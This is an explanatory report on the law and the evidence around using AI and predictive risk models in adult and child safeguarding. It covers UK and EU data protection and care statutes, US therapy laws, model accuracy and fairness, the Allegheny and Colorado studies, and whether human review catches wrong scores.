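Where the law permits an automated decision, the required safeguards work poorly in safeguarding cases. The man can contest the closure of his case only if he knows about it and understands what he could have had instead. If the decision also significantly affects his aunt, the council owes her the same information, and giving it to her could put him in danger. Law enforcement bodies have separate rules under the Act, which let them withhold the safeguards where necessary to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Article 22C,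 which would apply to the council, has no such exception.

### When a score is the decision

An organisation can have a person at the end of the process and still rely on an automated decision made earlier. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details of the calculation secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients decided whether to lend.

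The Court rejected that argument and held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the process in two. The customer would also be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not have the details.

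The nearest equivalent in safeguarding is a company that calculates risk scores for a council. Suppose its model gives the man a low score, and the council's screening staff close nearly every case with a score that low. On the Court's reasoning, the company made the decision when it calculated the score. The ruling would probably not apply if staff often departed from the score, so a council would need to know how often they do.

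The ruling has less force than this comparison suggests. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The Court was also concerned about a gap that arises when one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it, which would not arise if a council built and ran its own model. The ruling interprets the EU's Article 22 and does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. Under the new UK test, a court could still reach much the same result by finding that a social worker who always follows the score is not meaningfully involved.

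### Who may decide under the Care Act and the Children Act

Data protection law applies to any organisation. Councils must also follow the statutes that give them their safeguarding duties, and these were written with human decision-makers in mind.

Section 79 of the *Care Act 2014* lets a council authorise "a person" to carry out many of its adult care functions. For example, the council could pay a company to assess what help someone needs at home. But the section excludes functions under sections 42 to 47, which deal with safeguarding. The government's explanatory notes, under *Section 79* (2014), confirm that a council may not delegate the excluded functions to a third party. Ministers can change which functions are excluded by order.

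The exclusion is limited, because section 42, headed *Enquiry by local authority*, lets the council have others make its enquiries, as when it asks a doctor about the man's medicines. The enquiries are meant to enable the council to decide what should happen, and the council must make that decision itself. Councils also limit which enquiries they hand over. Coventry City Council's *Causing others to make enquiries* rules out handing over an enquiry if the other organisation may lack the necessary skills and knowledge, or if the case involves abuse by an organisation.

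It is doubtful whether using software counts as delegation. Section 79 is about authorising a person, which can include a company, and software is neither. On this view, a council that runs a model on its own computers is still carrying out its function itself, as it would be with a spreadsheet, and the section neither permits nor forbids this. If an outside company runs the model and the council simply acts on the model's results, the council comes much closer to handing the function to a third party, which section 79 gives it no power to do.

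A better argument against full automation comes from the wording of section 42. The council must have "reasonable cause to suspect" abuse, must make the enquiries "it thinks necessary" and must then decide what to do. Suspecting, thinking and deciding are things people do. A council has no mind, so the law treats its officers' thoughts as its own, which means that some officer must have had the thought. A high score could give a social worker reasonable cause to suspect abuse, but if nobody saw the score, it is hard to identify who suspected anything.

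English courts have also long held that a public body with a discretion must exercise it. It can adopt a general policy but must remain willing to depart from it in a particular case. A council that closed every case below a certain score, regardless of what else was in the file, could be challenged on this ground even if a person closed each one.

The explanatory notes under *Section 42* (2014) add that the purpose of an enquiry is to establish, with the individual or their representatives, what action is needed. An enquiry that consisted only of a software search of the man's records would not involve him.

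Section 47 of the Children Act 1989, in *Part V Protection of Children*, sets out the equivalent duty for children. If a council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, it must make or arrange the enquiries it considers necessary to decide whether to act. Section 79 of the Care Act does not apply here, because it covers only adult care and some mental health aftercare. The argument from the wording applies equally, since the council must suspect, consider and decide.

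Section 47 places the duty on the council without naming a profession, but local procedures do name one. West Yorkshire's *Child protection enquiries* gives the lead to the council's social workers, with support from the police, health professionals and teachers. If the threshold is met, an enquiry must start immediately after the agencies' strategy discussion. Under these procedures, software could not lead an enquiry even if the statute allowed it.

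In the bruising case, different rules would apply to the same software at different stages. The nurse's decision to raise a concern isn't a council function, so sections 42 and 79 don't govern it. If her trust let software decide from her note that there was no concern, the main obstacle would be Article 22B. Once the concern reached the council, software could sort the queue, collect records and suggest questions for the social worker. The council would need a person to decide whether the section 42 test was met and what to do about the aunt, to avoid Article 22B's restrictions and to show that it had exercised its own judgement.

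### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It does not apply to an NHS trust's use of AI within the UK. But a supplier that sells the same product in the EU has to comply, so British patients may use systems designed to meet the Act.

A health system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess it. The second is a list of uses. Three of them bear directly on health services:

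- deciding whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare, when a public authority uses the system or has it used on its behalf;
- evaluating emergency calls, or deciding which calls get an ambulance, the police or the fire service first;
- triaging patients in emergency healthcare.

Neither route covers a chatbot that reminds patients about appointments. Neither appears to cover a model that a social services department uses to estimate the risk of abuse, unless the model also helps to decide who is eligible for a service. The list does include systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so the same model could be high-risk when police use it but unlisted when a council does.

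High-risk status does not forbid automated triage. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require a nurse to approve each triage result before the patient receives it. An emergency department could comply by having a nurse watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, but this arrangement would not satisfy the stricter NHS policies.

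These duties are not yet in force. Amending legislation has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act's main requirement for AI that talks to patients is that suppliers design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A hospital in Paris could have an AI voice system ring patients after surgery, as long as the patients knew the caller was AI. The EU's data protection law would still apply if the system then made a significant decision about their care.

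### American laws on therapy and patient messages

UK data protection law has no rule against AI talking to patients as such. A follow-up call that only collects answers for a nurse to read involves no automated decision. But a symptom triage system that directs a patient to self-care instead of a GP may be making a significant decision with health data. The patient's explicit consent could make that lawful, but only if it was freely given, which it may not be if an online form is the only way to reach the GP.

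Illinois has gone much further, though only for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in effect since August 2025, prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly, including offering emotional support or reassurance to someone in distress. Professionals also may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval.

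The Illinois law's ban on direct interaction has no exception for conversations that a therapist watches, so on this point it is stricter than any of the English policies that accept "oversight". The law also applies to companies, because nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It does not cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that never claims to offer therapy may well not be covered either.

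Nevada passed Assembly Bill 406 a few weeks earlier and aimed it more directly at suppliers. A company may not offer an AI system specifically programmed to do what would count as mental or behavioural healthcare if a person did it, and may not claim that its system can provide such care. Professionals may not use AI to provide this care directly to patients. The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude a general chatbot, even one that is good at discussing depression.

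California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers a wider range of healthcare and instead lets a clinic send patients clinical information written by generative AI without anyone checking it. The message must carry a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. In an online chat the notice must stay visible throughout, and in an audio message it must come at the beginning and the end. If a licensed or certified health professional reads and reviews the message first, the clinic needs no notice.

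| Law | Whom it binds | What it permits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Licensed therapy professionals, and anyone offering therapy to the public | Scheduling, billing, notes and other support for which the professional stays responsible; the client must consent if AI is used with a recorded or transcribed session | Up to $10,000 for each violation |
| Nevada, 2025 | AI suppliers and mental health professionals | Administrative support, with the professional reviewing the output | Up to $15,000 for each violation; professionals also risk discipline by their licensing board |
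| California, in force 2025 | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI for clinical messages | Unchecked messages with a notice and a route to a human; checked messages without a notice | Enforcement through the rules on facility, clinic and medical licences |

These laws would treat the man with the bruises differently depending on why the AI contacted him. In Illinois, the therapy law would not normally apply if a clinic had a voice system call him about his blood pressure. But his therapist would break that law by having the system call to ask how he was coping at home, if it comforted him when he became upset. In California, both calls could be lawful with the right notice.

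None of the three laws mainly addresses what the system should do if he says his aunt grabs his arm. The Illinois ban reduces the chance that he will say it to a machine during therapy, but not during a call about his blood pressure. California's notice explains how to reach a human, which helps only if he is willing and able to do so himself.

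## Whether risk models can identify abuse and neglect

One argument for keeping AI out of safeguarding decisions is that it is too inaccurate. Whether that is true depends on whom a model scores and what staff do with the result. A model can be accurate enough to justify phoning a family but far too inaccurate to justify taking a child away. Most published tests involve children, so they provide only indirect evidence about adults such as the man with the bruises.

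### How often a warning is right

Three measures describe the accuracy of a model that flags people at risk:

- sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the model flags;
- specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged;
- positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flagged people who really are at risk.

Positive predictive value can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose a model with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity scores 10,000 children, of whom 1 per cent, or 100, are at risk. It flags 80 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 children. Of the 575 children flagged, 80 are at risk, so the positive predictive value is 14 per cent.

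Now suppose the same model scores 1,000 children whom someone has already referred to social services, and that 20 per cent of them are at risk. It flags 160 of the 200 at risk and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800. This time 80 per cent of its flags are right. The model is no better than before, but the children it scores are much more likely to be at risk. In general, if p is the share of people at risk (the base rate):

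positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A hospital would fall between these two cases. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) studied 260,294 emergency admissions to English NHS hospitals of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Hospital records linked 3.2 per cent of these admissions to maltreatment. At that base rate, about 35 per cent of the same model's flags would be right.

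Overall accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, can be misleading when few people are at risk. Community Care, a trade publication for social workers, reported that Somerset council was testing an algorithm to spot cases likely to recur, and that early work suggested "a success rate of 95%". If 5 per cent of cases recurred, a model that flagged none would also be right 95 per cent of the time.

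The opposite fault is flagging nearly everyone. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* tested whether a model could find abuse and neglect among children aged ten and under using only claims from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The model had a sensitivity of 98.5 per cent and a specificity of 9.5 per cent, so it wrongly flagged about nine in ten of the children who were not cases. Its overall accuracy was still 74.8 per cent, which is possible only if nearly three-quarters of the children in the test were cases. If 1 per cent of children in a population were at risk, about 1.1 per cent of those it flagged would be, so a flag would be almost worthless.

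### How likely harm must be before staff act

A flag that is right 14 per cent of the time may still be worth acting on, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p now be the probability that a particular child is at risk, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the child is not at risk, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

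p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Provided that each flagged child's risk is near the group's average, staff should then look into all 575 flagged children in the first example, even though 495 of them are not at risk. The average risk among the 9,425 children without a flag is about 0.2 per cent, well below the threshold.

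This fits the low threshold that English law sets for an enquiry, "reasonable cause to suspect". An enquiry may be no more than a conversation, so a false alarm usually does little harm, though a family under suspicion may be frightened and may stop seeking help.

Removing a child is different because a mistaken removal does enormous harm. If it is as bad as leaving an abused child at home, the probability of abuse needed to justify removal rises to 50 per cent. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 67 per cent. A flag with a 14 per cent chance of being right is far below both. Even a justified removal may not make the child safe. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a critical article, describes a woman who was physically and sexually abused in foster care and whose son was later abused there too.

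The rule for setting the threshold also assumes that an enquiry prevents the harm. If an enquiry prevents only a quarter of it, a miss that was 20 times worse than a false alarm counts as only five times worse, and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. The 575 flagged children would no longer meet it. An agency therefore needs to know how much harm its enquiries prevent as well as how accurate its model is. The ratio of 20 to 1 is a moral judgement and cannot be derived from data.

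### The What Works test in England

The models performed badly in the best-known British test, published in September 2020. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, worked with four English councils to predict eight outcomes that the councils' practitioners had chosen. One outcome was whether a child whose case the council had closed would return within 12 months and then be put on a child protection plan or taken into care. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study.

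The researchers built 24 models from three to seven years of council data. They varied the design to see whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions, and whether a model trained only on earlier cases could predict later ones. They then tested the models on cases with known outcomes that they had kept out of the training data.

The researchers decided beforehand that a model would succeed if its "average precision", roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all possible cut-offs for a flag, exceeded 0.65. No model passed. On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. Adding text improved results in some cases and worsened them in others.

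These results are poor but better than guesswork. A model that guessed at random would have an average precision close to the base rate, which was between 2 and 7 per cent for seven of the eight outcomes. Among 1,000 children of whom 50 are at risk, a model that matched the study's averages would flag about 25, ten of them correctly. A flagged child would therefore have a 40 per cent chance of being at risk, which is eight times the average and well above the 5 per cent threshold for an enquiry.

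Of the other 975 children, 40 are at risk. That is 4.1 per cent, barely below the overall 5 per cent, so the absence of a flag should give a social worker almost no reassurance. Clayton and colleagues warned that the models could discourage social workers from pursuing valid concerns. A lower cut-off would catch more of the 40 but raise more false alarms.

Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.65 on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen child who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. Clayton and colleagues dismissed this as an "easy win" because these scores were largely due to the many children who were not at risk.

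Wajid Shafiq, the head of Xantura, a company that sells such systems, objected that the study had not shown that machine learning cannot work. He cited his company's experience with real systems and the range of data they used. He had a commercial interest in the question, and Hackney council had dropped one of Xantura's systems in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". But he was right about the study's limits. Its researchers also acknowledged them, and thought more cases might improve the performance of just over half the models. Community Care reported that Michael Sanders, who led What Works, said it was up to anyone claiming success to prove it, and asked them to publish their models' results.

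The government has since offered councils advice, including chapters on bias and testing in *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024). In *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (March 2026), the Department for Education said it still had "limited information" about the tools councils used, and asked them which ones they used and whether anyone had evaluated them.

The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) surveyed councils, and 110 responded. Of these, 79 per cent used AI in children's services and 4 per cent had an AI strategy specific to those services, according to Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing*. Much of this use is probably not risk prediction. *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 council projects, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses.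 The magazine CYP Now reported a survey covering all council services, in which 22 per cent of councils using or exploring AI used predictive systems and 70 per cent used generative AI.

### Allegheny and the label problem

The most closely studied model in use is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses it to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The county commissioned reviews of the tool earlier than most agencies do. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) recounts that the researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analysed the tool's ethics before its launch, and that independent evaluators studied its effects afterwards.

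Published figures for the tool's accuracy differ. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites an internal county report from 2019 that put the AUC at 0.72, while *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* gives 0.78. The figures may come from different versions of the tool or different test data. Either way, the tool ranks children much better than chance but makes many mistakes.

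Both figures also measure how well the tool predicts a child's removal into foster care, which is a decision by officials and courts. Nobody has a complete record of which children suffered abuse, so developers train models to predict something that agencies do record, called the label. Officials and courts may leave an abused child at home because nobody noticed the abuse, or remove a child who would have been safe. A model trained on removals learns to predict these decisions, including the mistaken ones.

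| Model | Records it uses | What it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Child protection and other social services | Removal into foster care | 0.72 or 0.78 |
| Colorado county, in Grimon and Mills | Mostly past contact with child protection | Removal within two years | 0.76 |
| Denmark, in Rosholm and colleagues | Extensive background on child and family | Removal decisions | Above 0.87 |
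| *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* | Insurance claims | Abuse or neglect | 0.62 |

The Danish model looks the best by a wide margin. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues built it from 195,639 referrals in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (2024). But its AUC measures how well it predicts what Danish caseworkers and authorities did. If they consistently overlooked emotional abuse in well-off homes, for example, the model could miss it too and still score highly. The AUCs are also hard to compare, because each comes from a different population.

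Asking people directly about abuse produces differing estimates of how common it is. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* compares two Australian sources from 2021. One put the prevalence of physical abuse at 32.0 per cent and of sexual abuse at 28.5 per cent, while the other reported that 14 per cent of people had experienced physical and sexual abuse as children. The sources used different definitions, age ranges and methods. Without an agreed measure, the developer of a risk model cannot simply look up which children to count as abused.

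Developers can reply that an imperfect label can still be useful. Removal usually follows serious concern, and it is one of the stronger signs of danger in an agency's own files. Developers can also check the scores against records that the model never used. In Grimon and Mills's study, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. That is good evidence that the scores reflect danger as well as officials' habits, though hospital records depend on someone taking the child to hospital.

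### Race and poverty

The label problem can also make a model unfair in a way that standard tests won't detect. Suppose a poor district and a rich district each have 1,000 children, 50 of whom are abused. Families in the poor district have more contact with benefits offices, housing staff and the police, so the agency finds 30 of the abused children there and 15 in the rich district. A model trained on those records would rate children in the poor district as twice as likely to be abused, and it would look accurate when tested against the same records.

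The model's inputs can make this worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the Allegheny tool, raises the concern that people who have sought help from the state may be disadvantaged by the records this leaves. A parent who pays privately for drug treatment may leave no such record.

New York City's child protection agency uses a model with 279 variables. Defector reports that they include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and past contact with the agency, even where the agency found no abuse or neglect. The city trained the model on cases in which a child came to severe harm, which is a better label than whether a child was removed from home. But because the model counts past contact, one unfounded report can raise a family's score when the next report arrives. The agency defends its algorithms by saying that they only prioritise cases for staff to review.

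Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because neighbourhood and past contact can stand in for it. Even perfect labels would not make every error rate equal across groups. Suppose a model finds 60 per cent of the children at risk in each of two groups, and half its flags are right in both. If 10 per cent of the first group are at risk, then out of 1,000 children the model correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags another 60, which is 6.7 per cent of the 900 who are safe. If 5 per cent of the second group are at risk, it wrongly flags 30 of the 950 who are safe, or 3.2 per cent. A safe child in the first group is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged, even though flags are equally accurate in both groups.

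An agency could equalise false alarms by using a different cut-off for each group, but then a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both. The agency has to decide which kind of equality matters most. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* proposes a method for asking the people involved what they consider fair.

Audits of the Allegheny tool show how hard it is to get a firm answer about racial disparities. "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions" concluded that workers reduced the disparities in the tool's decisions. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the county had used a different dataset, prepared differently, for its own analysis. The researchers' data lacked two of the county's variables, including one that marked families with active cases. The county then sent new data on referrals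 from January 2015 to July 2018, and the researchers redid their work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). Outside auditors rely on the agency under audit for data, and their answer can change depending on which referrals they count.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Whether a model helps children depends on how staff respond to it as well as on its accuracy, since they might ignore an accurate model or think harder because of a mediocre one. The most direct test is to give some workers a model's scores, withhold them from others and compare what happens to the children. Grimon and Mills ran this test with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022.

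Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they investigated about 30 per cent. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A score of 1 meant a less than 0.5 per cent chance that the county would remove the child within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance, and a score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance.

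The score left out the new allegation. It mainly summarised the household's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up. A child with no such history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, although state law required an investigation. Managers encouraged workers to consult the tool but let them make every decision.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, combining six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies and visits related to drugs or alcohol, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see scores than for other children (p = 0.046, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the tool did nothing). Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but this result was just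 outside the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

The tool had its largest effect on the most severe harm. About 1.5 per cent of children in the comparison group were among the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample for harm, and the tool cut that share by 60 per cent. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They had specified the six kinds of visit beforehand, but not the index that combined them. Visits with an explicit diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect, and the trial found no significant change in repeat reports or removals.

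Several checks make the overall result more believable. All six kinds of visit became less common, and most other ways of combining them gave similar results. Some workers tried to see a score but couldn't because of a temporary fault, and the children in those cases fared about the same as the comparison group. But the trial covered only one county and belonged to a research programme that the tool's developer helped to lead. Until other agencies repeat it, the trial is encouraging evidence of a benefit but not proof.

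Workers carried out about as many investigations as before but chose different families. Surprisingly, they did not investigate children with high scores more often. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the comparison group, and investigators more often found injuries on the children they did visit. The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When workers could see a score, they wrote more about custody, other children in the home and changes since earlier reports. The benefit came mainly in cases where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes or had a long discussion.

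The score may therefore have worked mainly by saving workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills could not rule out that seeing any number, high or low, reminded teams to consider the family's past. If so, a well-written summary might help as much as a risk score.

Without the tool, Black children in the trial were nearly twice as likely to face an investigation as other children with the same risk score. With it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Gaps in harm between groups also appeared to narrow, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported strong significance, which Grimon and Mills later traced to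 a fault in how their software ran the test.

The law would not have allowed the trial to test a model acting alone, so Grimon and Mills calculated what might have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, children would have done no better than they did when workers used the tool. Relying on the model alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it. These results support giving scores to the people who make the decisions, but not basing decisions on the scores alone.

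### Comparison with human judgement

Community Care reported that Rebekah Pierre of the British Association of Social Workers responded to the What Works study by saying that "human connection is the heartbeat of social work" and that datasets cannot replace relationships. In a poll of 129 social workers for the same study, no more than 26 per cent supported any single use of prediction, and 34 per cent thought nobody should use prediction at all.

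Pierre is right that a score cannot earn a frightened child's trust, but workers make many safeguarding decisions before anyone meets the family. In Colorado, the teams had a few minutes, a caller's account and some old records. A worker deciding whether to open a case can't draw on a relationship with the family unless someone on the team already knows them.

Human judgement at this stage is also unreliable. Grimon and Mills calculated from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. A child's chance of help should not depend on a social work team's workload or location, but in two English councils, teams with heavier caseloads took a smaller share of cases further, while in a third they took a larger share.

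In the Colorado trial, teams that couldn't see the model's scores evidently overlooked some children whose records contained plenty of warning. Among children with the highest possible score of 20, those whom these teams decided not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the scores, the children with a score of 20 whom they didn't investigate were only about 0.1 standard deviations above average.

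A predictive model gives the same score to the same record every time, whereas two social workers may disagree. But this consistency also means that if the model scores a certain kind of family wrongly, it does so throughout the county. One social worker's prejudice affects only the cases she handles, and a colleague may notice it. An agency can correct a model's error everywhere at once, but only if it looks for the error and has the outcome data to find it.

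For an NHS service, the sensible comparison is between staff with a model and staff without one. A model that misses four-fifths of children at risk is dangerous if staff treat an unflagged child as safe. It does much less damage if staff keep raising concerns as before and use the flags only to find children they would have missed. A policy that bans AI from "safeguarding decisions" without further detail does not distinguish between these two uses.

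### Language models and written notes

Most of the models above work mainly from structured records, such as dates, codes and numbers of past reports, but much of the evidence in a safeguarding case is in written notes. A language model could search years of these notes for a pattern that no single clinician has seen, such as three unexplained injuries recorded at three different clinics.

The What Works researchers got little from text, but they were working in 2020 with older techniques. Recent models are far better at reading it. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters, small enough for an agency to run on its own computers without sending records elsewhere. The model identified the categories of substance mentioned in reports of child maltreatment investigations from a Midwestern US state. Experts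 reviewed 900 cases and found a precision of 92 to 100 per cent for several categories. The study also notes that earlier work used language models to detect mentions of domestic violence and firearms in such reports.

That test was easier than finding hidden abuse for two reasons. The model classified only reports that an earlier stage had already marked as involving substance problems, so the base rate was high, which raises precision. The investigators had also already written down what they found, so the model only had to recognise statements like "mother tested positive for opioids", whereas a nurse who sees bruises and hears an odd explanation has to judge whether they point to abuse.

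Language models do less well when the task needs professional judgement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, where each family had a plan with goals and a long series of case notes. The models could help trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Deciding what counts as progress depends on knowledge of social work practice that is not written in the notes.

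Neither study used ordinary clinical notes, and there is still little evidence on those. In *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, Moon, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for signs of abuse in a counselling conversation instead of a written record. A health service that wanted to screen its notes would need to test the screening on its own patients, including people whose abuse no clinician had recorded, since they are the ones it is meant to find. The test would be difficult and slow because somebody would first have to identify those people by other means.

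Any such system also depends on what staff write. A language model could reasonably suggest that the nurse speak to the safeguarding lead if the note fully described the man's bruises and his aunt's answer. If the note contained only "bruising, patient clumsy", the model might link it to similar earlier entries, but it could just as easily summarise them all as a history of clumsiness.

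## Whether human review corrects AI scores and drafts

Most health service policies accept AI output once a staff member has checked it, which protects patients only if the checker catches the mistakes. In one American county, child protection staff often made sound decisions despite wrong risk scores because they could look at the family's records themselves. Checking AI-written text is harder because a draft can leave out the fact that would expose the problem.

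### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it. The nurse would make an error of omission if she dropped her worry about the bruises because the man had a low risk score. She would make an error of commission if she reported his aunt because of a high score, despite a letter on file explaining that his new medicine causes bruising.

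Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a tool's correct advice, often after seeing the tool make mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova review research on both tendencies in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have relied on automatic cues instead of seeking information themselves. Time pressure and complex tasks increase this reliance, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces it. In studies of algorithm aversion, people have knowingly accepted less accurate results to gain some control over them.

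If a service keeps warning nurses about the software's mistakes so that they don't rely on it too much, they may start to dismiss its correct alerts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to find, while most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from predictions about what people will do. Safeguarding involves both finding out whether someone gripped the man's arm and predicting whether he will come to harm next month.

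### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

From August 2016, Allegheny County's screening tool gave call screeners a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The tool used two models, one predicting whether the county would remove a child from home and the other whether someone would report the child again. It displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

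A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. Some database queries returned zeros in the live system, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the scores screeners saw with the correct ones, which could still be calculated afterwards. A trial that gave screeners false scores about real children would be unethical, so the fault offered a rare chance to study how screeners respond to wrong scores.

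The researchers looked at decisions from before the launch up to December 2017. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports.

Screeners did take notice of the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the launch, but chose different ones. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory label on the correct score, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They also departed from the tool often, and more often when it was wrong:

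| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Among families that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers' visits also supported the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the others.

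Screeners were much worse at correcting scores that were too high. Inflated scores below the top band made little difference to their decisions. They investigated most of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, though some of these families may have warranted investigation on other grounds, since a correct score of 17 is still high. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers can catch children a model has missed than that they can spare families it has wrongly flagged.

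The results also don't show that anyone realised the scores were wrong. Screeners may have listened to the caller, read the records and reached their own view. They limited the damage in individual cases, but the fault continued, and the county discovered it only some time after the launch.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why review worked as well as it did. Screeners still had the caller's account and the original records, and had time to look at them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers did not know whether new recruits would do as well. The tool displayed a number without reasons. An explanation might have helped screeners spot the fault, or it might have convinced them that they could skip the records. A language model's output nearly always reads like an explanation, so a concern is that people who check AI drafts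 will skip the source records too.

### Overrides and racial disparities

In "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions" (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny workers' decisions with those the tool's scores implied, and found that the workers reduced racial disparities. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) attributes this reduction to workers overriding the tool's mistaken decisions.

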